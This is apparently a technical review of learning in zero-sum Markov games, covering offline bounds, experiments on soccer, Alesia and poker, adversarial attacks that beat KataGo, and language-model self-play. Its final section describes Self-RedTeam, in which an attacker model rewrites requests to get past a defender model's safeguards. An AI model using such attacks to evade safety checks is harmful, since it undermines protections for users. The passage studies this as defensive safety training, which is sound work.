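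Cui and Du's algorithm has a gap of at most about √(C*SABH³/n) after n recorded games, where C* measures how rare the necessary deviations are in the data. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) replaced AB with A + B. In its discounted setting, S(A + B)C*/((1 − γ)³ε²) observations are enough, and this rate is optimal for every target accuracy. Replacing AB with A + B reduces the data needed by a factor of 2.5 with five actions per player, and by a factor of 50 with 100 actions.

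For linear games, *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (2022) states the coverage condition in terms of features. It adds up the term √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) from OMNI-VI's bonus along the games in which one player follows an equilibrium policy and the other deviates in the worst way. The gap is at most 4β times this total. Data on one position can therefore substitute for data on a similar one, and the condition has to hold for only one equilibrium of the game. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) improves the rate to nearly the best possible. For values that need not be linear, *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) uses the candidates that fit the data to compute upper and lower bounds on the value of any policy.

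Some datasets contain no rewards, only the actions of experts who play an equilibrium. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a learner can copy these experts. When the policy is stored as a table, copying can fail completely, because a best response to the copied policy may lead to states that the experts never reached, where the learner has no data on how to act. With linear features, the learner can use data from similar states. The number of expert games it needs grows with dH⁵C²/ε², where C compares the features that a best response would produce with those in the data.

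C can be finite even if the experts never visited some of the states. It is 1 if all states and actions have the same features, but such features cannot represent the experts' policies. Good features have to separate states that call for different play and ignore other differences. No method that only watches the experts can avoid some dependence on C. If the learner can ask the experts what they would do in any state it reaches, the number of questions depends on d instead of C. A neural-network version of this interactive method clearly outperformed plain copying in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four.

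### Games with uncertain rules

These guarantees assume that the learner plays the same game that produced its data. In a robust game, the transition probabilities may differ from those in training by up to a fixed amount, and the learner prepares for the worst case. Work on robust games with large state spaces is recent, and its rates are weaker.

Gai and Shi study robust games with linear features for any number of players. With a simulator, their algorithm needs about H⁹d³/ε⁴ samples, the first such guarantee for these games. In online play, where the learner can also sample from transitions within the allowed range, its regret grows as dAH²√T, where A is the largest number of actions any player has. The simulator bound grows faster as ε shrinks than the best table-based bounds, which scale as 1/ε². Linearity helps less in robust games because the worst-case transition probabilities need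 not be linear in the features, even when the original ones are.

Zhou and Wei's algorithms aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). In an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, each player's marginal policy in a CCE is a minimax policy. This fails if each player guards against a different worst case, because the two worst-case payoffs no longer sum to zero. Zhou and Wei keep the game zero-sum by having the uncertainty always work against the same player, such as a defender who faces both an attacker and equipment failures. Their theorems for general function classes depend on assumptions about coverage and the function class, and they have complete results only for tables, linear functions and some kernels. They also note that their regret bound does not certify an approximate equilibrium, because it compares the value of the policy pair being played with the minimax value and does not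 test either policy against a best response.

### Policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, in small steps that raise its estimated return. *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2022) gives such an algorithm with function approximation and proves that it finds a near-optimal policy with polynomially many samples and steps, under standard conditions on the game and the function class.

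In a game, a learner's final policy may be worse than the average of its policies during training. Suppose in matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 from the loser, the agent shows heads with probability ½ + x and the opponent with probability ½ + y. The agent's expected payoff is 4xy. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, x grows by 4ηy and y shrinks by 4ηx, so x² + y² is multiplied by 1 + 16η². With η = 0.05, each step takes the players 2% further from the equilibrium, and they spiral outwards until they reach pure policies. Each player's average probability of showing heads can still be close to ½.

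In *Policy Optimization for Markov Games*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues analyse a family of methods that run a matrix-game learning rule in every state while slowly updating the values. Their guarantee is for the average policy. Policies stored in a table are easy to average, but averaging the weights of two networks does not average their policies, so a learner with a large network would have to store many copies of it. Guarantees for the last policy need a modified learning rule. Wei and colleagues proved in 2021 that optimistic gradient steps, which correct each gradient by how much it has changed since the previous step, converge in discounted zero-sum games. Their analysis treats every state separately and does not cover function approximation.

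### Computation and neural networks

The rates count only observations, not computation time. OMNI-VI runs in time polynomial in the number of features, actions and episodes, and it computes values only for states it encounters. The exploiter method has a better rate, but it has to search all the surviving candidates for the most optimistic one. According to *The Power of Exploiter*, nobody knew how to do this efficiently for general function classes, even in MDPs. The method of Huang and colleagues also needs less data but runs more slowly.

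It is also unclear whether the neural networks used in practice satisfy the assumptions. *Decentralized Optimistic Hyperpolicy Mirror Descent* (2022) lists linear, generalised linear and kernel models among the classes with a low eluder dimension, but not ordinary neural networks. *Learning Two-Player Markov Games* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies networks using kernel models, which are linear formulas with possibly infinitely many features. These models describe very wide networks that change little during training better than they describe networks that learn their own features.

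A larger network is more likely to be able to represent the true Q-function and the results of Bellman updates, but the theorems require more data for a larger function class. If the class can represent these functions only approximately, the exploiter method's guarantee worsens by about H√d times the error. With H = 10 and d = 900, an error of 0.01 can raise the bound on exploitability by up to 3, in a game where no return exceeds 1.

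## Experiments on small games with a known solution

In a small game, an experimenter can measure a policy's exploitability, which is the gap between the game's minimax value and the return the policy guarantees. Value iteration gives the minimax value to any accuracy, and solving the MDP that the opponent faces when the policy is fixed gives the exact guaranteed return. Some experimenters instead train an opponent to beat the policy, but that opponent may miss the best reply, so the loss it inflicts is only a lower bound on exploitability.

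Playing against an optimal opponent is a weaker test. In the exit game, an agent that always stays earns the full value of 0.760 against the minimax opponent, although its policy guarantees nothing.

### Littman's soccer players

Littman's 1994 soccer game takes place on a grid of four rows and five columns, and the two players' moves happen in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the player standing there keeps or gains the ball. A defender can therefore win the ball by standing where the attacker wants to go. After a goal, worth one point, the players return to their starting squares and one of them gets the ball at random. The game has 760 states and 19,000 Q-values, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

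Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning. One policy of each kind trained against a random opponent and the other against a second learner of the same design. He then tested them against a random player, against a hand-built policy with simple rules for scoring and blocking, and against a challenger. The challenger was a Q-learner that had trained for a million steps against the frozen policy. Each test lasted 100,000 steps, and every step had a 10% chance of ending the game in a draw, which imitates the discount factor. The percentages below leave out the draws:

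| Learner | Training opponent | Won against random | Won against hand-built | Won against challenger | Decided games against challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% | 4,300 |
| Minimax-Q | Minimax-Q | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% | 4,400 |
| Q-learning | Random | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% | 5,500 |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% | 1,200 |

The four policies did about equally well against the random opponent. A Q-learner did best against the hand-built opponent, but Littman found that it had by luck learned a perfect defence against that opponent. The matches against the challengers showed that Q-learning is weak in this game because it produces pure policies, which a good defender can always block.

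The rules favour neither player, so a minimax policy should at least break even with any challenger. Littman concluded that a million steps had been too few for minimax-Q to converge. The hand-built test supports this, because the two policies scored differently, and a converged minimax-Q learner would do equally well whatever opponent it had trained against. A million steps give each Q-value about 53 updates on average, and far fewer in positions that rarely arise against a random opponent. Because the learning rate shrank at every step, an entry first updated near the end, when the rate was 0.01, kept 99% of its arbitrary starting value.

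Win percentages exaggerate the difference between minimax-Q and Q-learning, because the players were trained to maximise discounted return. About 10,000 draws occur in 100,000 steps, each ending a discounted run of play, so the return is roughly wins minus losses, divided by 10,000. Against their challengers, the minimax-Q policies had returns of about −0.13 and −0.11, and the Q-learning policies −0.55 and −0.12. The Q-learner trained against another Q-learner never scored against its challenger, but it conceded so few goals that its return was about the same as those of the minimax-Q policies.

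The challengers were not best responses either. By the same calculation, the Q-learner trained against a random player lost 0.68 to the hand-built policy, more than the 0.55 it lost to the challenger trained to beat it.

### Soccer with 900 weights

Lagoudakis and Parr tested least-squares policy iteration (LSPI) on a 4×4 version of the soccer game in which a goal ends the game. Their 36 features per action pair depend on whether the attacker is closer to the goal than the defender is, and whether the players are within two squares of each other. Each of the four combinations has its own features, such as the attacker's distance from the goal and indicators for the defender's position. The defender's values are the negatives of the attacker's, so the same weights work for both roles.

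The training data came from up to 500 games of about 60 steps each, between players who moved at random. The largest training sets held at most 40,000 transitions, or about 3 for each of the 12,000 Q-values in a full table and 44 for each weight. LSPI ran for at most 25 iterations and the game had only 480 states, so it needed to solve at most 12,000 different linear programs, compared with the million that Littman's learner solved.

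Each learned policy then played 1,000 games against the exact minimax player, and Lagoudakis and Parr repeated the experiment 20 times. The learned players improved with more training games, but Lagoudakis and Parr suspected that approximation error would keep the learned players from ever matching the optimal player. Because the opponent played the minimax policy rather than a best response to each learned policy, the learned policies may also have had weaknesses that these games did not reveal.

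On an 8×8 grid, the table has 201,600 entries, and Lagoudakis and Parr used 1,400 weights. They thought an exact solution would take too much computation, so they built a benchmark player by fitting the same 1,400 features to two transitions for every state and action pair, one for each order of moves. LSPI produced strong players after at most 2,000 random games. These players came close to the benchmark, which shows that random games supply nearly as much useful information as a full sweep of the game. The comparison does not measure how far either player is from optimal, because both are limited by the same features.

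Lagoudakis and Parr then moved the policies from the 8×8 grid to a 40×40 grid without further training, which they could do because the features use distances scaled between 0 and 1. The policies almost matched the benchmark player, which also came from the smaller grid and which Lagoudakis and Parr judged only by watching it play. The comparison used discounted scores with γ = 0.8. Players start at opposite ends of the field, so the quickest possible goal takes 40 moves and counts for 0.8³⁹, or about 0.0002 points. Slower goals count for even less, so the score is a poor measure of how well a player handles a long struggle for the ball.

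### Flow control

Their second test had a simpler structure. A router sends jobs to a server's buffer, and the state is the number of jobs waiting, up to 100. In each round, the router chooses a 20% or 90% chance that a job arrives, and the server chooses a 10% or 80% chance that one leaves. The cost grows with the square of the queue's length and also depends on the two choices. The router minimises the discounted cost, with γ = 0.95, and the server maximises it.

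Lagoudakis and Parr gave each of the four action pairs the features 1, s, s² and s³, where s is the queue's length, for a total of 16 weights. A table would have about 400 entries. After about 100 random episodes of 100 steps each, the learned routers and servers were indistinguishable from the optimal ones when playing against optimal opponents.

This game suits approximation unusually well. The features represent the cost of a single round exactly, because it is a quadratic function of s. The optimal policies switch from one action to the other at a threshold, and players need to randomise in at most one state, so small errors in the values do little harm. Soccer has neither advantage, since a single step can decide who has the ball and attackers often have to randomise.

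### Factored values for teams

With more players, even one state's matrix game can be too large to solve. Suppose five players face four opponents and each player has five actions. The team of five has 5⁵ = 3,125 joint actions and the team of four has 5⁴ = 625. The Q-function has almost two million entries per state, and the linear program for one state has 3,126 variables and 3,751 constraints.

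Lagoudakis and Parr, in *Learning in Zero-Sum Team Markov Games Using Factored Value Functions*, reduce the program by assuming that Q is a sum of terms, each of which depends on the actions of only a few players. In their example, one term depends on players 1 and 2 and opponents 1 and 2, another on players 2 and 4 and opponent 3, and so on, for five terms in all. The reduction works as follows:

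1. The average of a term depends only on how often its own small group of players chooses each combination of actions. The program can therefore use 105 group probabilities in place of 3,125 joint ones.
2. Groups that share a player must agree on that player's probabilities, which adds a few linear constraints.
3. The program removes the opponents one at a time. Opponent 4 appears only in terms that involve no other opponent except opponent 3. For each action of opponent 3, a new variable holds the lowest total that opponent 4 can force. The same step then removes the other opponents.

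The result is a program with 121 variables and 215 constraints that has the same solution as the full one.

The probabilities for different groups of players can agree with one another without fitting any joint strategy for the whole team. Suppose that three players each have two actions, and that under the probabilities for every pair, its members always choose differently. Each player's own probabilities can be consistent across the pairs, but three players cannot all choose differently when there are only two actions. In such cases, Lagoudakis and Parr add probabilities for larger groups, which makes the linear program bigger. The team in their example avoids the problem because its groups form a chain.

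The reduction is exact only if Q has the assumed form. Lagoudakis and Parr were still running a flow-control experiment with several routers and servers when they published, so the example shows how much computation the method saves but not how well the resulting policies perform.

### Alesia

Perolat and colleagues (2015) tested their algorithm on Alesia, a game of simultaneous bets. A token starts in the middle of a five-square board, and each player has a budget of 20. Each round, both players bet at least 1, unless they have nothing left, and the token moves one square toward the higher bidder's goal. The player who pushes the token off the board wins.

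The game has 2,205 non-terminal positions, few enough to solve by value iteration, but about 223,000 combinations of position and bets. Perolat and colleagues trained on 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 randomly chosen combinations, at most 4.5% of the total. They used regression trees, which split the positions and bets into regions and assign one value to each, so they didn't have to design features. They ran 10 iterations with one to five evaluation steps each, and repeated every experiment 20 times.

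Longer evaluation reduced the error faster in the first few iterations, but shorter evaluation left a smaller error at the end, for all three sample sizes. This matches the paper's bound, in which errors build up with every extra fit. The paper suggests starting with many evaluation steps and reducing the number later.

Even with 10,000 samples, the learned values were inaccurate in some positions. The scales on the published error maps reach maximums between 0.64 and 0.80, depending on where the token is, for values that lie between −1 and 1. Perolat and colleagues mainly measured the mean squared difference between the learned and exact values, and did not test the policies against a best response. Value error is an unreliable guide to exploitability, as the exit game shows.

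Pérolat later used Alesia to test an algorithm in which each player learns independently. The algorithm converged in practice with function approximation, although his proof covers only exact values.

### Randomly generated games

Garnets are games or MDPs that a program generates at random, so the experimenter knows every transition probability and can compute the exact solution. In the single-agent version in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (2016), each state and action leads to a fixed number of randomly chosen next states, with random probabilities. Only 10% of the states give a reward. Each state also gets a different random string of zeros and ones as its features, which avoids the suspicion that a designer tuned the features to the problem.

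Pérolat and colleagues (2016) compared LSPI and a related method with quasi-Newton versions of both, using Garnets with 50 or 100 states and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99. They report that the quasi-Newton versions were significantly more stable and performed better. A reviewer on the ICML page was less convinced, calling the differences in one figure "hardly significant" and asking why an advantage visible in another figure had disappeared. The experiments support the claim that shorter steps reduce oscillation, but they show less clearly when the final policies are better.

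*Learning Nash Equilibrium for General-Sum Markov Games from Batch Data* (2016) uses turn-based Garnets with any number of players. Learners that reached a smaller Bellman residual on the data also tended to have better strategies. The residual bounds guarantee a small loss only when the residual is very small, so this result is evidence that larger residuals are informative too.

Random games may be easier than games that people design. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022) draws the probability of every possible next state at random. Play then spreads over the whole game whatever the players do, so concentrability is low and an opponent can hardly steer play towards a state where the estimates are wrong. In Alesia, by contrast, the players' bets limit what they can bet for the rest of the game.

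### Merging similar states

The simplest form of approximation gives one value to a group of states. Ishibashi, Abe and Iwasaki (2025), in *Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games*, merge states whose true Q-values differ by at most ε for every pair of actions. They solve the smaller game and use its policies in the original one. They test this on Littman's 760-state soccer game, modified so that a goal ends play.

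As ε rose from 0 to 2, merging reduced the number of states almost linearly from 760 to 1. With ε below 0.6, the duality gap was about the same as without merging. By linear interpolation, merging removed roughly 30% of the states at ε = 0.6. With larger values, the gap grew sharply because players often repeated their previous moves without making progress, which a best response could exploit.

The experiment also required the full solution before merging, so it saved no computation. It shows how much precision the game needs. The paper leaves finding good groups efficiently as an open problem and suggests that groups found in one game might be useful in related ones.

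With Littman's learning-rate schedule, minimax-Q brought the gap close to zero in the unmerged game after a million steps. Littman's policies still lost to their challengers after as many steps. Differences in measurement may explain part of this discrepancy. Ishibashi and colleagues estimated the gap by Q-learning, which can miss the best response, and a loss of about 0.1 per discounted run looks much smaller on a scale from 0 to 2 than a record of 37.5% wins.

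### Measured losses and proven bounds

Ishibashi and colleagues prove that the duality gap after merging is at most 12ε/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this bound is 2,400, although the gap in this game cannot exceed 2. The measured gap at ε = 0.2 was close to that of the full game.

Most of that excess comes from looseness in the proof. Ishibashi and colleagues show that merging changes the Q-values by at most D = ε/(1 − γ). A player who uses a minimax policy for Q-values that are off by D gives up at most 2D per round, or 2D/(1 − γ) in total. The gap for both players together is therefore at most 4ε/(1 − γ)², which is 400ε at γ = 0.9. This bound is 30 times smaller, but at ε = 0.2 it is still 80.

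The general bounds can also be uninformative. With γ = 0.9 and values between −1 and 1, the bound for approximate value iteration is 180 times the error in each iteration, so it is uninformative once that error exceeds 0.011. The errors in Alesia were far larger in some positions.

Lagoudakis and Parr do not report a direct comparison on the 4×4 grid, although computing the residual there takes only 480 linear programs. The experiments mainly support the direction of the bounds, since performance worsened as ε grew and, in Alesia, extra evaluation steps raised the final error. Neither soccer nor Alesia seems close to the worst case that determines the size of the bounds.

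### Testing with trained exploiters

Since 2022, researchers have used small games partly to check the tools they need for large ones. A 2022 study by Ding and colleagues on non-exploitable strategies compares several learning methods on two random games. In the tests without neural networks, the methods that solve a matrix game in each state reduced exploitability considerably faster than self-play and other baselines, especially in the larger game.

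In its experiments with neural networks, the 2022 study estimated exploitability by training a deep Q-network against each frozen policy and recording the highest smoothed return it reached. To check the method, the study applied the same test to the exact equilibrium policy. The estimates were very close to zero and sometimes negative. True exploitability is never negative, so a negative estimate means the trained opponent fell short of a best response.

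This check shows that the test does not find weaknesses where there are none. It is weaker evidence that the test finds weaknesses that do exist, because checking that would require policies with known flaws. Littman's hand-built player did better than a trained challenger, which is a reason for caution.

Viano and colleagues (2026) measured the gap of policies that imitate equilibrium play in a small zero-sum gridworld. Plain copying fitted the experts' recorded moves perfectly with three kinds of features, but the gap reached zero only with features taken from a neural network. Policies copied using a table or features based on the players' relative positions stayed exploitable despite the perfect fit. Both of these representations reached a small gap when the learner could ask the experts about new states.

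Experiments measure the gap to equilibrium exactly only in fairly small games. Viano and colleagues compute it in tic-tac-toe, but in Connect Four they use win rates against opponents of different strengths, even though the game's solution is known. *NashPG* (2025) takes a similar approach in poker, which is not a Markov game. It computes exact exploitability in the small variants Kuhn and Leduc poker. For larger games, it trains an exploiter for 10,000 updates and also plays matches of 1,024 games between the final policies.

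### Hand-chosen features and easy exploration

Lagoudakis and Parr tried "a wide variety of basis functions" before settling on their soccer features, and they could test each attempt against an optimal player and keep what worked. Their result shows that a good set of 900 weights exists for this game, but not that a designer could recognise one in a game without a known solution. The features also encode much of the strategy. For example, whether the attacker is closer to the goal than the defender determines whether anyone can still intercept, and a learner in an unfamiliar game would have to discover such facts. Regression trees did not have this advantage in Alesia, and their values were far off in some positions.

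Small games also make it easy to collect data. Two random players on the 4×4 grid score after about 60 steps, so a few hundred games visit most of the situations that matter. On the 8×8 grid they need about 180 steps. Lagoudakis and Parr never trained a player on the 40×40 grid because they expected that random players would rarely meet or score there.

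## Evidence from large games without a known solution

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions (Wang, Gleave et al., *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022), so nobody can compute its minimax value or find an exact best response to a Go program. Researchers evaluate policies for such games by playing them against available opponents, or by freezing a policy and training an attacker to beat it, as Littman did with his challengers.

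As in small games, a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability. Calculating that bound requires the minimax value, which is usually unknown. If the players swap sides after every game, however, the value averages to 0, because one side's value is the negative of the other's. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a policy that loses 97% of its games to an attacker averages −0.94, so its exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. An attacker that wins only 30% of its games gives a bound of −0.4, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative.

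Results against available opponents can be misleading too. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares learning agents over 1.33 million games of a card game. One setting controlled how often an agent trained against fixed outside opponents instead of copies of itself. Changing this setting produced the agent that did best against a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models, but that agent was among the weakest against the other trained agents.

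### AlphaZero as approximate policy iteration

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the classic example of learning in a large zero-sum game. It played chess, shogi and Go, which are turn-based, so the program never has to solve a linear program. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Training repeats three steps:

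1. In each position, a tree search looks ahead, guided by the network's probabilities and values, and counts how often it explores each move.
2. The program chooses its move according to those counts, and plays both sides until the game ends.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the search's counts and its value predicts the result of the game.

*Deep Policies for Width-Based Planning in Pixel Domains* (2019) interprets this loop as policy iteration whose greedy step looks several moves ahead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the network as approximating policy evaluation and the tree search as approximating policy improvement.

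The convergence proofs do not cover this procedure. Winnicki and Srikant cite AlphaZero as a practical success of lookahead, but their proof assumes exact lookahead and discounting. AlphaZero explores only the lines of play that look promising, and Go has no discounting, so searching one move deeper does not shrink errors by a fixed factor. A deeper search helps because it reaches positions that are closer to the end and easier to judge. *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves convergence when the results of complete simulated games are used as value estimates, as in AlphaZero, and the lookahead is long enough.

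AlphaZero also estimates the value of a joint policy rather than a worst-case value, because it learns from the results of games in which both sides follow the current policy.

*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that AlphaZero plays much better with lookahead search than its extensively trained network does alone. The paper describes the lookahead as a step of Newton's method on the Bellman equation, with the trained network providing the starting point.

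Playing strength is weak evidence about the minimax value. KataGo, an open-source Go program trained in AlphaZero's style, beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. These results show that the professionals and ELF OpenGo were exploitable. They do not bound KataGo's exploitability, because a best response to KataGo need not play like a strong Go player.

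### Attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested this by training attackers against KataGo. They treated Go as a two-player zero-sum Markov game in which the victim's policy is fixed. The attacker makes only legal moves and can run KataGo's network on any position, but it cannot read the network's weights.

The attacker learns as AlphaZero does, except that it plays against the frozen victim instead of itself, trains only on its own moves, and uses the victim's network in its tree search to predict the victim's replies. A new attacker would lose every game to a full-strength KataGo, so it starts against early, weak versions and moves on to stronger ones as its win rate rises.

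The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and beat it in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against the patched program with about 14% of KataGo's training compute, lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. This "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Against the unpatched program, it won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move (a measure of the amount of search) and 72% of 50 games when it used 10 million. KataGo is already superhuman at about 64 visits per move.

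The attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. A Go expert who co-wrote the study learned the method from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

During these games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. Its value estimate was therefore wrong by almost the largest possible amount. Its predictions were much better on ordinary self-play games, so an average over those games would barely reflect this error. An attacker that can steer every game into such a position still causes the full error, which is why the average-error bound includes the concentrability coefficient.

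In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. Soon afterward, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new networks, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continued and expanded training on cyclic positions. The second was a nine-round arms race in which a KataGo network trained partly against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved network. The third was a new Go program trained with a vision transformer, a type of network that processes the board differently from KataGo's convolutional network.

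They judged each defence by training new attackers against the finished program. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and with figures from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the second study:

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
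| 2022 network, no defence | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 network, trained on cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 network, trained on more of them | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 network, also trained on the two attacks above | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
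| Network after nine rounds | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Network after nine rounds | New cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Network after nine rounds | New cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker take two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. All the other attacks in the table exploit the cyclic weakness. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer agreed that the new attack on the nine-round network and the attack on the transformer were still cyclic.

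The defences worked against the attackers used in training. After nine rounds, the final network beat every earlier attacker, given enough search. But a new attacker that had not trained against the intermediate networks needed less than 5% of the victim's compute to win 81% of games at 512 visits. Humans find the variants of the attack about equally easy to stop, but the network had learned to handle only the rings in its training and failed on slightly different ones.

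Defence also made attacks harder. The new attacker's win rate stalled at 4% when the nine-round network searched with 4,096 visits, and the retrained attackers mostly did worse against heavy search. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that the approach could succeed with ways to find many different attacks using less compute. They suspect that self-play contributes to the vulnerability, because playing only against a copy of itself gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions.

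In August 2026 KataGo's public training run began to use transformer networks for self-play, because they are stronger and more efficient than the earlier networks. The strength ratings on the project's site come from games between KataGo networks, which might still inflate the ratings slightly, according to a note there. Such ratings also cannot reveal a weakness that all the networks share. The vision transformer result gives reason to doubt that a new architecture alone removes the cyclic weakness, although that program was much weaker than the 2026 networks.

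### Measured exploitability in games with hidden information

Researchers have computed exact exploitability for neural networks in games larger than soccer or Alesia, but mostly in games such as poker, which fall outside the Markov-game model because players hold private information. The value of a public situation in these games depends on which hidden cards each player is likely to hold, which depends on how both have played. The Bellman equation for Markov games and the error bounds built on it therefore do not apply. The results still show how close deep learning can come to equilibrium play in games where exploitability can be computed.

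The studies usually score a pair of policies in a two-player zero-sum game by half the pair's duality gap. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) both use this measure. The first notes that a program can compute it exactly in small and medium-sized games by going through the whole game tree.

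*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) compared algorithms on five large hidden-information games. Over the previous decade, researchers had developed special algorithms for such games, drawing on game-theoretic methods such as fictitious play, because they believed that ordinary self-play with deep networks fails there. In more than 7,000 training runs, these special algorithms failed to outperform generic policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

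*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents VRPO, an algorithm that builds on policy-gradient methods. The test games are more than 10,000 times larger than Leduc poker. With five training runs per setting, VRPO's exploitability was over 15% lower than that of every method it was compared with, and it used about 5% more computation. This relative improvement does not show that the policies are near equilibrium. For the largest games, the study evaluates agents through matches against each other instead of exploitability.

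*BluffJAX* (2026) reports that a uniformly random player has an exploitability of 0.46 in Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, and 2.37 in Leduc poker. Deep CFR, which uses neural networks to approximate a standard poker-solving algorithm, came close to equilibrium in Kuhn poker within 100 iterations but did poorly in Leduc. In the study's six other games, agents play against one opponent trained in advance, so their exploitability is unknown.

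Oshi-Zumo, a bidding game similar to Alesia, is the game in this work closest to a simultaneous-move Markov game. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) uses a version with hidden information, in which up to 625 private situations can share one public situation. Grouping the private situations by the player's legal actions, into as few as five groups, was enough to model the game perfectly. As with the merged soccer states, good play can require fewer distinctions than the size of the game suggests.

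When exploitability cannot be computed exactly, trained attackers can still track progress. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained new agents to exploit frozen versions of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The new agents earned about 1.0 units per round against a version with 10,000 training steps and about 0.25 against much later versions. Solly became harder to exploit, at least for this type of attacker, but the remaining 0.25 suggests that it was still some distance from equilibrium.

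### Language models that play against themselves

Since 2025, researchers have trained large language models by self-play in games that they describe as zero-sum Markov games. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the full text describing the game so far and an action as the model's complete reply, with the players taking turns. One model plays both sides, and each side receives 1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game. Training compares each result with the average for the same game and side, because otherwise the advantage of moving first would look like good play. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning.

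*SPIRAL* trains on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation, the last two of which hide information. It adds the action history to the state to make it Markov, but the history does not reveal the opponent's card. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) likewise calls its social language games zero-sum Markov games, although each player receives only a partial observation that includes its own private information. *Stratagem* (2026) extends SPIRAL's formulation. The minimax theory of Markov games does not directly apply to the games with private information, even when a paper calls them Markov games.

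This work succeeds in its aim of improving reasoning in general. After 400 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, improved its average score on eight mathematics and reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average to only 39.7%.

The game results are much weaker evidence about equilibrium play. SPIRAL's model won 50% to 52% of its games against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier, which could happen if it was improving slowly, had stopped improving or was cycling between strategies. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fixed commercial model, its win rate averaged 59.5% across six games. *SPIRAL* includes no test against an opponent trained to exploit the final model, although Kuhn poker and tic-tac-toe are small enough to compute exploitability exactly.

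*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write new two-player zero-sum games within fixed templates. A second model writes its own version of each game from the same rules, and GameSmith rejects the game if the two versions ever disagree about an outcome. This produced 26 new games, some with hidden information. Training a small model on a larger model's games raised its average on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play then raised it to 64.9. Most of the gain does not depend on games, because training on the same amount of ordinary reasoning data from the larger model gave 60.8. The evaluation measures reasoning, so it does not show how exploitable the model is in any of these games.

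### Attackers and defenders in safety training

Exploitability is the quantity that matters for safety training, because real users will look for a model's weak points. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) turns the search for these weak points into a two-move zero-sum game. In its method, Self-RedTeam, an attacker rewrites a request to try to get it past the defender's safeguards, and the defender answers. A separate model judges the result. One language model plays both roles, and half of the original requests are harmless, so the defender cannot win by refusing everything.

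At a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe, as scored by the judge. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores 0 and an unsafe answer scores less than 0. A defender that always refuses guarantees itself 0, so the minimax value is at least 0. If the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and push the value below 0, a contradiction.

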